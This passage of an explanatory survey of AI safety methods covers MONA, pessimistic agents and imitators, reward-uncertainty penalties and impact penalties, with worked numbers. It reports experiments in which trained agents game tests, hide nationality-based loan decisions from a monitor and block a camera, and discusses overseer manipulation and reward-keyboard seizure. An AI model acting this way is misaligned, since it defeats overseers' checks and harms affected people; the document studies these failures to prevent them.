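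In the hotel example, the agent has an incentive to influence the survey and the supervisor's opinion of it, but no incentive to influence guests' answers next month. It could still learn to write surveys that fool the supervisor.

The proof is short and relies mostly on the diagram having no arrow from later states to the approval. If the supervisor waits for the guests' ratings before approving the survey, a path runs from the survey through those ratings to $r_i^A$, and the incentive returns.

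### Three experiments

The researchers built three small environments in which ordinary training was likely to produce reward hacking over several steps. In each, they used the same feedback for ordinary training and MONA, but only ordinary training passed later rewards back to earlier actions.

**Coding.** Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for length. Since the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training could improve its performance.

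After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had begun writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its solution returned the input unchanged. Every test was correct and the code passed them all. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Across ten random seeds per method, MONA scored lower on the observed reward but higher on held-out tests.

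MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, but the first step earned no extra credit for making the code in the second step easier to write. The score didn't measure coverage, so it didn't reward varied tests either. The variety presumably came from the model's existing tendencies, so this result depends partly on starting with a decent model.

**Loans.** The same kind of model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. In the invented data, cash flow predicted the correct label 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

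The ordinary agent scored well above 0.4, and the monitor penalized almost nothing. The researchers then changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and the change did not affect its score. The researchers ran each method five times.

The monitor seems to have contributed little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded mentions of nationality, but the pattern of results stayed the same. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

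**Camera.** The third environment is a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box.

The agent put one box in the hole when it had a one-step horizon and accurate approval, but blocked the camera when it had a long horizon. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) checked the data the researchers had released for a neural-network version. The ordinary agent ended up hacking 91.5% of the time and doing the task as intended 7.7% of the time, compared with 0% and 99.9% for MONA.

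The researchers also started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the habit in about as many steps as it took to learn the task from scratch, so MONA can remove this hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it. But the approval came from a policy that already solved the task in the intended way, which real overseers seldom have.

A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to lead to collusion, but the agents tried sharing their price limits and then settled on competitive bidding, as they did under MONA. The team had also tried more realistic tasks, but at the time it was hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. The three successes are therefore evidence about what happens when a multi-step hack is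 available and easy to learn, but little evidence about how often one is.

### The horizon setting

A designer can choose something between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning by letting the agent count the rewards of the next $M$ steps. Written so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, the objective is

$$E\left[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) \;+\; r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\right].$$

At $M = 2$, the hotel agent counts next month's ratings when it writes the survey, so it again has a reason to write leading questions. In the camera grid, a longer horizon generally made the agent better at the task and more likely to block the camera.

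The best horizon depended on the quality of the approval. With random noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task, but it hacked less than an agent with very noisy approval.

The safe range also depended on how many steps the hack took. In a version of the grid with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could look without learning to hack. Designers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess low.

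A discount factor also reduces the weight of later rewards, but any factor above zero still gives them some weight. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value, so a reward of 10,000 at that distance still counts for about 10. In the hotel example, ordinary training favors the neutral survey only if $\gamma$ is below a third, and that threshold would be lower if the guests' ratings counted for more.

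When $M$ is more than 1, rewards beyond an action's horizon can still influence it indirectly. At $M = 2$, the first action gets credit for rewards at steps 1 and 2. But the reward at step 3 affects which second action the agent learns to take, and that choice affects the first action's estimated value. An agent can also end up carrying out a hack longer than its horizon if the preparations happen to earn reward early.

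A longer horizon does not always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a one-step agent earns 91 in total and a two-step agent earns −91. This would happen if one path gave rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and the other gave −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent compares 1 with −1 and takes the first path. The two-step agent compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. Only an agent that looks all three steps ahead chooses the first path because its total is higher.

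The size of a step matters as much as the number of steps. An agent can do little harm in a step that is a single click, but it could complete an entire hack in a step that is a month of unsupervised work, so a horizon of 1 would offer no protection. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately.

### Letting outcomes influence approval

The other setting is how much the approval depends on what happens after the action. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

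| Source of the approval | What the agent can learn |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Plans that the overseer can understand |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | Plans that the forecasters understand, including hacks they foresee but don't report |
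| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | Also hacks that the overseer can be led into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Most hacks, except those the simulator can't reproduce |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | Everything ordinary reinforcement learning would teach |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, because people can often recognize a good plan that they couldn't have come up with. Their main experiments used this type of approval.

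They also tested a version of the fourth option on the loan task. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision. The score for that decision became the approval, replacing a language model's rating of the application. Although the agent being trained couldn't coordinate with its own later self, it soon learned to write applications that led the frozen copy to decide by nationality. Changing the nationality changed the decisions again, even though the optimization was still myopic.

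Ordinary training had gone through a similar stage. Early on, a frozen decision-maker given the agent's rewritten applications did almost as well as the agent itself, so the hack needed little coordination between the two steps. Later the agent found a better hack that relied on it making the second decision too. Freezing the second step blocks only this later hack.

Heath studied a different weakness, that a practical overseer has to learn what to approve. He trained two simple classifiers on the camera grid, one to predict intended behaviour and the other hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In his best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

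That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails at everything has little opportunity to hack, and longer training might have made this one competent, brought the hacking back, or both. Heath's 91.5% and 0% figures also come from the original team's data, not from new runs, so the main neural-network result still lacks an independent replication.

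### Single-step hacks and Move 37

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the coding task, the agent could write a long chain of conditions that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. Some agents did this until the penalty on long code outweighed the reward. Sycophancy is another example, since a single flattering reply can earn a high rating.

A clever enough agent might also find a single action whose description misleads the overseer into approving it. Farquhar and colleagues think single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less damaging than multi-step ones. That seems reasonable for small steps, where the agent has few options and the overseer can look at each one closely.

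The clearest drawback of myopic objectives is that they can miss good plans that nobody would have approved in advance. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training rewarded winning, however strange the moves looked. To learn them, a MONA agent would have needed an overseer who could see their value before the game was over.

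In Go this would hurt performance with no benefit, since the reward is exactly what the designers want. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling plan with a high score could be brilliant or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues accept losing some brilliant plans in return for better evidence that the remaining ones are safe. MONA agents could still exceed human performance, for example by working much faster or by finding plans that people recognize as good once they see them.

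The researchers did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025, because developers could still notice and fix most reward hacking. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failure is unacceptable and the monitor isn't fully reliable. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor misses.

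Wang and colleagues list MONA among the remedies for deception in AI agents. No developer appears to have announced a deployed model trained with it.

### Ngo's objections and the replies

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against myopic training in 2020, five years before MONA. His main practical objection was that judging actions by their predicted consequences is much harder than judging the consequences themselves. For example, AlphaGo's designers only had to recognize a win, but to approve each move they would have needed to understand Go better than the program they were trying to train. Ngo thought this requirement could have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

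Rohin Shah, later the senior author of *MONA*, replied that someone has to make predictions anyway when the consequences take decades to appear. Designers shouldn't want the agent to make those predictions alone, because its idea of a good outcome may be wrong. Shah also expected AI systems to help the overseer. In *iterated amplification*, copies of an AI help a person break hard questions into easier ones. In *debate*, two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. If either method works, the overseer could stay ahead of the agent while both improve.

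Ngo also considered a compromise in which the overseer watches the whole episode before approving or disapproving of each action separately. This makes the overseer's job easier. But if the agent's first ten actions manipulate the overseer into admiring the result, the overseer will approve of all ten, as ordinary training would have reinforced them. The later loan experiment with the frozen decision-maker supports Ngo's argument.

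A more theoretical objection is that every approval function is equivalent to some ordinary reward. Let $A(s,a)$ be the approval for action $a$ in state $s$, and define

$$R(s,a,s') = A(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} A(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. An agent that plans perfectly for $R$ takes the same actions as a myopic agent that maximizes $A$. This follows from the standard equation for long-run value, with $A$ in the place of the value.

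In the hotel example with $\gamma = 1$, the converted reward is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 for a neutral survey and 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 for a leading one. Adding the guests' ratings of 0.7 and 1.0 brings the totals back to the original survey scores of 0.9 and 0.8. The converted reward subtracts exactly what the agent stood to gain from distorting the survey. So Ngo is right that the two are equivalent, but hardly anyone would write that reward without working out the approvals first.

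Shah replied that human mistakes have different effects in the two kinds of feedback. A small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, while a small error in approval probably won't. He mentioned the well-known case of an AI agent in a boat-racing game that drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person watching would not have approved the individual turns that kept it circling.

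Ngo wasn't convinced, because approval good enough to train a highly capable agent has to track consequences, which creates the same incentives. An overseer who approves of whatever leads to more berries will approve of gaining power if power leads to more berries. Shah answered that the overseer would disapprove on seeing the agent try to take over the world. Ngo replied that an equally attentive overseer could also have given that attempt a low reward.

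Manipulation is the hardest case for myopic training. Ngo imagines an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, reads the propaganda in the prediction and is persuaded by it. If the overseer can't predict the book in that much detail, the propaganda has no effect, but then the overseer also can't reward other plans that depend on such details, such as building a rocket, which may depend on making the right bolts months in advance.

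The disagreement is largely about whether people can give useful approval without forecasting the results. Shah thought they often can, because most human decisions follow habits and principles. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the organs, and they don't seem to reach that judgement by calculating outcomes. Ngo expected such judgements to be too weak a guide for agents that invent new strategies.

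The experiments support Shah's view for simple tasks. Feedback from a language model that judged only whether tests were correct, or whether an application mentioned nationality, was enough to train useful agents without multi-step hacking. But both tasks had only two steps, and there was an obvious standard for judging the first. Designing a rocket takes many more steps, and the first has no obvious standard, so Ngo's argument about demanding tasks remains largely untested.

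### Myopic training does not guarantee myopic goals

Ngo and Shah agreed that a model trained myopically may still think far ahead. If an overseer approves actions for their long-term benefits, the agent has to work out those benefits to predict the overseer's approval. Similarly, a chess student graded on each move, and never on winning, still has to plan several moves ahead to get good grades.

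A model that plans in this way does so to win approval, but it could also have long-range goals of its own. It might pick these up from the text it learned from or from an earlier stage of training. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model with a strong character may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. It might even use a single step to commit itself to a plan for later steps. The control-incentive theorem doesn't rule this out, because it only covers what the training objective rewards. MONA will reinforce such a plan if each step also happens to win the most approval.

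Selection outside the training algorithm can also favour long-range behaviour. Suppose 100 agents learn to collect stamps, and myopic training updates each one every 10 days. Every 50 days, the designers replace the 50 agents with the fewest stamps by copies of the 50 with the most. An agent that gives up stamps today to collect more next month is then more likely to be copied, even though the myopic updates don't reward it for this.

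If one agent starts with this habit, always finishes in the top half and keeps the habit during training, the number of agents with the habit doubles with each round of copying, reaching 64 after the sixth. After the seventh round, on day 350, all 100 have it. Engineers do something similar by hand when they try many training settings and keep the ones with the best long-run results.

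## Pessimistic agents: acting on the worst plausible case

Unlike a myopic agent, a pessimistic agent can plan arbitrarily far ahead. Its uncertainty limits what it does, because it judges actions by the worst case it still considers plausible.

Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Designers of a capable agent can't list every bad outcome in advance, so this one is meant to avoid failures nobody has described to it.

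### How the agent chooses

The agent starts with a large collection of *world models*. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from the agent's next action and everything that has happened so far. Each also has a weight, which is the agent's degree of belief in it, and models that predict well gain weight by Bayes' rule. A pessimism setting $\rho$ between 0 and 1 determines how many models the agent takes seriously. At every step the agent does the following:

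1. Rank the models by weight and keep them, from the top, until their combined weight exceeds $\rho$.
2. Work out each policy's expected reward under every kept model (on a scale from 0 to 1) and note the lowest.
3. Find the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. Decide whether to follow this policy or let a *mentor* choose the action. The mentor is a person or a policy known to be safe.

In symbols, with $\mathcal{M}_\rho$ for the kept models and $V_\nu^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, the agent's policy is

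$$\arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\rho} V_\nu^{\pi}.$$

For the last step, the agent samples a world model and a model of the mentor according to their weights, and computes what the mentor would earn. It defers if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Suppose an agent runs a greenhouse and has three models left. In model B a new fertilizer kills the crop, and in model C warmth lets a pest spread. The numbers are invented:

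| Plan | Model A (90%) | Model B (8%) | Model C (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the usual settings | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Raise the temperature | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Use the new fertilizer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |

An agent that averages over the models uses the fertilizer, which has an expected value of 0.83. The pessimistic agent's choice depends on $\rho$:

| $\rho$ | Models kept | Plan | Worst-case value | Value if A is true | Value if B is true | Value if C is true |
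|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | A | New fertilizer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | A, B | Higher temperature | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | A, B, C | Usual settings | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

If model A is true, to which the agent assigns a high probability, raising $\rho$ from 0.85 to 0.99 reduces the reward by a third. But the agent's reward then never falls below 0.50.

A more pessimistic agent also defers to the mentor more often. Suppose the mentor's policy has a value of 0.75 under the drawn models and the random margin is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent then defers with probability 12.5% at $\rho = 0.99$, 5% at 0.95 and never at 0.85.

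Without a mentor, the more cautious agents would never use the fertilizer, so they would never collect evidence against model B. If the mentor tries the fertilizer and the crop thrives, model B loses its weight and the agents can use the fertilizer from then on.

### What the agent guarantees

The safety guarantee concerns *unprecedented events*, meaning anything that has not yet happened in the agent's history. Pick such an event $E$, for example the death of the whole crop. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the real world until $E$ happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards, and let $w_E$ be its initial weight. The probability that the agent itself ever takes the action that first brings about $E$ is at most

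$$\frac{1-\rho}{w_E}.$$

As long as $E$ hasn't happened, $\mu_E$ has made the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can lower its weight relative to the true model's. The true model's weight is unlikely to fall far. If $\rho$ is close enough to 1, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

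The designers don't have to define $E$, or even be able to recognize it when it happens. But the collection must contain the true model of the world and models complex enough to detect $E$. The agent also avoids unprecedented good events, since the proof doesn't assume $E$ is bad.

The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of 0.1, and each extra bit needed to describe a model halves its weight. For an event that takes 20 bits to describe, $w_E$ is about one in ten million. Keeping the risk below 1% then requires $1-\rho$ to be about one in a billion.

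The performance guarantee is that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring goes to zero. This holds for every $\rho$ below 1, so more pessimism doesn't weaken this long-run guarantee. However, the theorem gives no bound on how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that no useful bound can hold for all environments, because some contain traps that an agent can't leave.

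Cohen and Hutter expect the agent to do better than a human mentor, but their argument for this is informal. Roughly, a 99% pessimistic agent can exploit any pattern it is at least 99% sure is real, and people seem to miss many such patterns. The argument is plausible at 99%, but the safety guarantee in the 20-bit example requires 99.9999999%, and the agent can be that sure of far fewer patterns. They also cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that a cruder agent that always assumed the worst possible outcome did more harm than good.

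The safety guarantee does not cover actions the mentor chooses. If the mentor causes $E$ once and rewards continue, the evidence refutes $\mu_E$, and the agent may cause $E$ itself from then on.

The guarantee also doesn't rule out harm from gradual changes. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer who tests the choices for fairness will eventually be 99% sure that they are biased, which would probably never have happened under the mentor alone. This is consistent with the theorem because the mentor may make the choice that finally convinces the observer. The bias is harmless here, but a real harm could build up in the same way.

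Since each world model also predicts rewards, pessimism could help against reward hacking. Suppose an agent can't tell whether its reward reflects its operators' satisfaction or the number typed on a certain keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values this plan no higher than the satisfaction model predicts, which is presumably very low. Cohen and Hutter offer this only as an informal argument and say that reassuring arguments deserve extra scrutiny.

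### An imitator that asks when unsure

The same idea addresses the weakness of ordinary imitators as base policies: they give some probability to actions people would never take. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proposes an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns it. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

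A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all heavier models, so a smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models. Suppose the imitator has three plausible models of the people who manage a company's servers:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Install an update | 30% | 39% | 33% | 30% |
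| Delete the database | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0% |
| Ask an administrator | – | – | – | 10% |

An ordinary imitator would average the models and give deletion about 1%. The pessimistic imitator rules it out because one plausible model does.

Cohen and colleagues, whose earlier result showed how an agent can exploit an ordinary imitator, suggest using the pessimistic one as the base policy for a KL limit. Let $\nu(x)$ be the pessimistic imitator's probability for action $x$ and $\tau(x)$ the true demonstrator's. If the true model is among the plausible ones, $\nu(x) \le \tau(x)$ for every action, because the lowest of several numbers can't exceed any of them. For any agent policy $\pi$,

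$$\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\nu(x)} \;\ge\; \sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\tau(x)}.$$

The left side is the KL divergence from the imitator, and the right side is the divergence from the real demonstrator. An agent that stays within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the demonstrator. With an ordinary imitator that assigned a 1% probability to deleting the database, a limit of one nat allowed the agent to delete it 36% of the time. With the pessimistic imitator, no finite limit allows any deletion if the administrators never delete the database.

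The true model stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its initial weight. Designers therefore need to estimate $w$ and set $\alpha$ well below it.

Disagreement between the models uses up the KL budget. The imitator's probabilities for the three actions in the table add up to only 0.9, so an agent that always acts has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.9)$, or 0.105 nats, per decision. After a hundred such decisions, it would have used more than 10 nats, even if it pursued no reward. If the models have no action in common, the divergence is infinite. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act, ideally by asking a person for help.

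### How often it asks

In a small simulation, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had the imitator take over from a travel agent who sends restaurant preferences for three fussy clients. The imitator considered about half a million models of the travel agent, and clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. A client needed a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help in about 4% of the steps that required a decision.

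If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|A|$ is the number of possible actions, the general bound is

$$E\left[\sum_{t} \theta_t^3\right] \;\le\; \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

A finite sum of cubes means that requests become rarer over time but may never stop. For example, an imitator that asked with probability $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would satisfy such a bound. After a million steps, it would have asked about 2,000 times and would still be asking about once every thousand steps.

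The bound is useless as a forecast. In the travel example, where $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$, it is about $2 \times 10^{50}$ if all models start with equal weight. The researchers don't know whether the dependence on $\alpha$ can be improved.

A further theorem guarantees that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator, but it is similarly weak. By the end of a travel run, the guarantee applies only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$, so in practice it covers only things the demonstrator would never do.

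Neither the pessimistic agent nor the imitator has a tractable version for rich collections of models. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained networks might serve as an approximation, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every important possibility.

*Consensus sampling*, introduced in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), is a similar method that can run on existing models. The system picks one of $k$ models at random and draws an answer from it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the three server models give exactly the pessimistic imitator's probabilities, except that the system gives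 no answer 10% of the time instead of asking. With $R = 2$, this falls to 1%. The protection depends on at least $s$ of the models being safe, and models trained on similar data may share a fault.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses a simpler test. The agent acts on its own when its situation resembles one it has already asked about, and otherwise asks a mentor. It is meant to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would.

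### Lowering the reward where the reward model is unsure

For language models trained with RLHF, much of the uncertainty is about the reward. The max-min method for correlated proxies selects the policy that performs best under the worst true reward consistent with an assumed correlation with the proxy. A more common approach is to train several reward models and lower an answer's score when their ratings differ.

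Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining $K$ scores $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ are versions of one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-r_i/\beta}\right).$$

They set $\beta$ to the weight of the KL penalty, though a designer could choose a separate value. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. A common shortcut is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. This is exact for normally distributed scores if the multiple is $1/(2\beta)$.

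Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −2. The average is 1.2 and the formulas give:

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Variance shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 |
| 0.1 | −1.84 | −13.0 |

In the last row, the shortcut gives a far lower score than even the lowest-scoring reward model, so the scores don't justify a strong variance penalty in this case.

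Taking the lowest score can do worse than averaging when the group is small or its members make similar mistakes. A variance estimate from five models also has a relative error of about 71%. All these rules assume that disagreement is a sign of error. Singha (2026) states this assumption explicitly in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* before testing such a method in gridworlds and on simulated robots. If all ten models overrate padded answers, they agree on the wrong score and no rule in the table corrects it.

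### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) build the pessimism into a single reward model. They first train an ordinary reward model on recorded preferences. Then they repeatedly use it to select the highest-scoring of 64 answers, and lower the scores of the selected answers relative to ordinary ones. A second term in the objective penalizes the model for mispredicting the recorded preferences, so training should lower high scores only where the data don't support them.

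They trained 1-billion-parameter models to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model compared the results with human summaries. The table shows the win rates, with the KL divergence from the starting policy in brackets:

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model ruined the summaries, but training on the pessimistic one produced the best result in the table. Adding the penalty to pessimistic training made the results worse, because it kept the policy from moving to good summaries far from its starting point.

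The improvement over the usual method is tiny, though, at 40.8% against 40.2%. The gap was wider on a second task, continuing film reviews positively, at 98.3% against 91.8%, as measured by the same model that had supplied the preferences. Xu and colleagues also prove that their method competes with any best-of-$n$ policy that the preference data cover well, if the reward model can represent the true reward. The proof does not extend to behaviour that the data cover badly, and the experiments used only small models.

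### Caution in best-of-n

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) apply pessimism to best-of-$n$ without changing the reward model. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from each answer's reward and keep the answer with the highest adjusted reward. Exploration methods in reinforcement learning use the same kind of error as a bonus for novelty.

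The researchers trained the network on answers to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and then tested it there and on two harder sets. A 3-billion-parameter model supplied 512 answers to each question. The table shows how often the chosen answer was correct:

| Questions | Reward only | Reward minus error | Lowest error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
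| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

Caution greatly reduced the damage from taking too many samples. On GSM8K, choosing by reward alone peaked at 79.3% before falling to 71.5%. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical-looking answer would have worked better.

Some of the gain may come from formatting. On one question, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the cautious method ranked it 996th. On another, the cautious method chose a short, correct answer in the right format that the reward model alone had ranked 976th. The method can't catch a reward hack that is already common among typical answers, because the network learns to predict those too.

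In a separate run on GSM8K, accuracy rose from 71.2% with no caution to 81.0% at a caution strength of 0.8, then fell slightly to 79.8% when only the error counted. A strength of 0.6 gave 80.2%, so the setting did not need to be tuned very precisely. Networks that predicted the features more accurately tended to be worse at choosing answers, apparently because they also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

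### Can conservative training increase reward hacking?

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that making an early stage of training more conservative increased reward hacking in a later stage. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO on recorded preferences at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online on school mathematics problems. The proxy reward was the average score of three small reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers.

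To measure hacking, they divided each reward by its initial size, subtracted the true reward from the proxy and added up the difference over the periods when it was positive:

| $\beta$ in the first stage | Hacking measure | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The paper calls this a perfect correlation, but three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six. All three runs also used the same model family.

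The measure is a bigger problem. The difference was negative for most of training, which means the proxy had mostly fallen behind the true reward. In the least conservative run it reached about −3 million. The formula gives a number of that size if the first accuracy measurement was zero and a later one was around 36%, because it then divides by a tiny constant meant to prevent division by zero. If so, the run's low hacking score may simply reflect an unlucky first measurement.

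The comparison also changes two things at once, because $\beta$ sets the penalty strength in the online stage as well. Isolating the effect of early conservatism would require the same online penalty in all three runs.

The proposed explanation doesn't fit the measurements well either. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data, which makes the reward models easier to fool. But the answers' entropy, a measure of their variety, was almost the same in all three versions, and the most conservative version's answers were the closest to the training data. Sahoo and colleagues also prove in their appendix that a higher $\beta$ should increase entropy, whereas their explanation requires entropy to fall.

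So the experiment gives little reason to think that conservative training causes reward hacking, but there is still reason to doubt that it prevents hacking later. The first stage keeps the model close to its original behaviour, but the online stage introduces a new proxy reward and measures distance from the newly trained model. How far the model then moves depends on the online penalty and the length of training.

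Better evidence that more caution isn't always safer comes from an earlier experiment, in which a heavier KL penalty brought back reward hacks because the base model already had them. Pessimism has the same weakness. When every plausible model shares a mistake, or the mentor's habits are harmful, more caution makes the agent stick more firmly to that mistake or those habits.

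## Impact penalties, target levels and risk aversion

Pessimism restrains an agent only while the agent is uncertain. An agent with a confident and accurate model of the world can still do damage if its proxy reward leaves something out. Designers can restrain such an agent through its goal. They can penalize it for changing what it is able to do, give it a target level to reach instead of a score to maximize, or make each extra dollar worth less to it than the last.

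### Charging the agent for its impact

A factory robot that earns reward only for assembling widgets might break a conveyor belt to save a few seconds. Correcting the reward afterward won't repair the belt, and the designers can't list in advance everything the robot shouldn't break.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a penalty that needs no such list, called *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). It relies on the fact that breaking things makes many goals harder to achieve, including goals unrelated to the job. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent learns how well it could pursue each one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward it could expect for auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and write $\varnothing$ for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

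$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The setting is $\lambda$, the price of changing the agent's abilities.

In one of the paper's gridworlds, the agent gets 1 point for reaching a goal, and a crate stands in the way. Suppose the short route takes five steps and jams the crate into a corner for good, while a detour takes seven steps and leaves the crate movable. Suppose also that jamming the crate lowers the auxiliary values by a quarter in total, and that ordinary steps don't change them. (These numbers are invented, apart from the paper's discount factor of 0.996.) Reaching the goal ends the episode, so all the auxiliary values drop to zero and the agent pays the full $\lambda$. The value of each plan is then:

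| $\lambda$ | Short route | Detour | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.984 | 0.976 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.972 | 0.966 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 0.158 | 0.322 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.496 | −0.195 | 0 |

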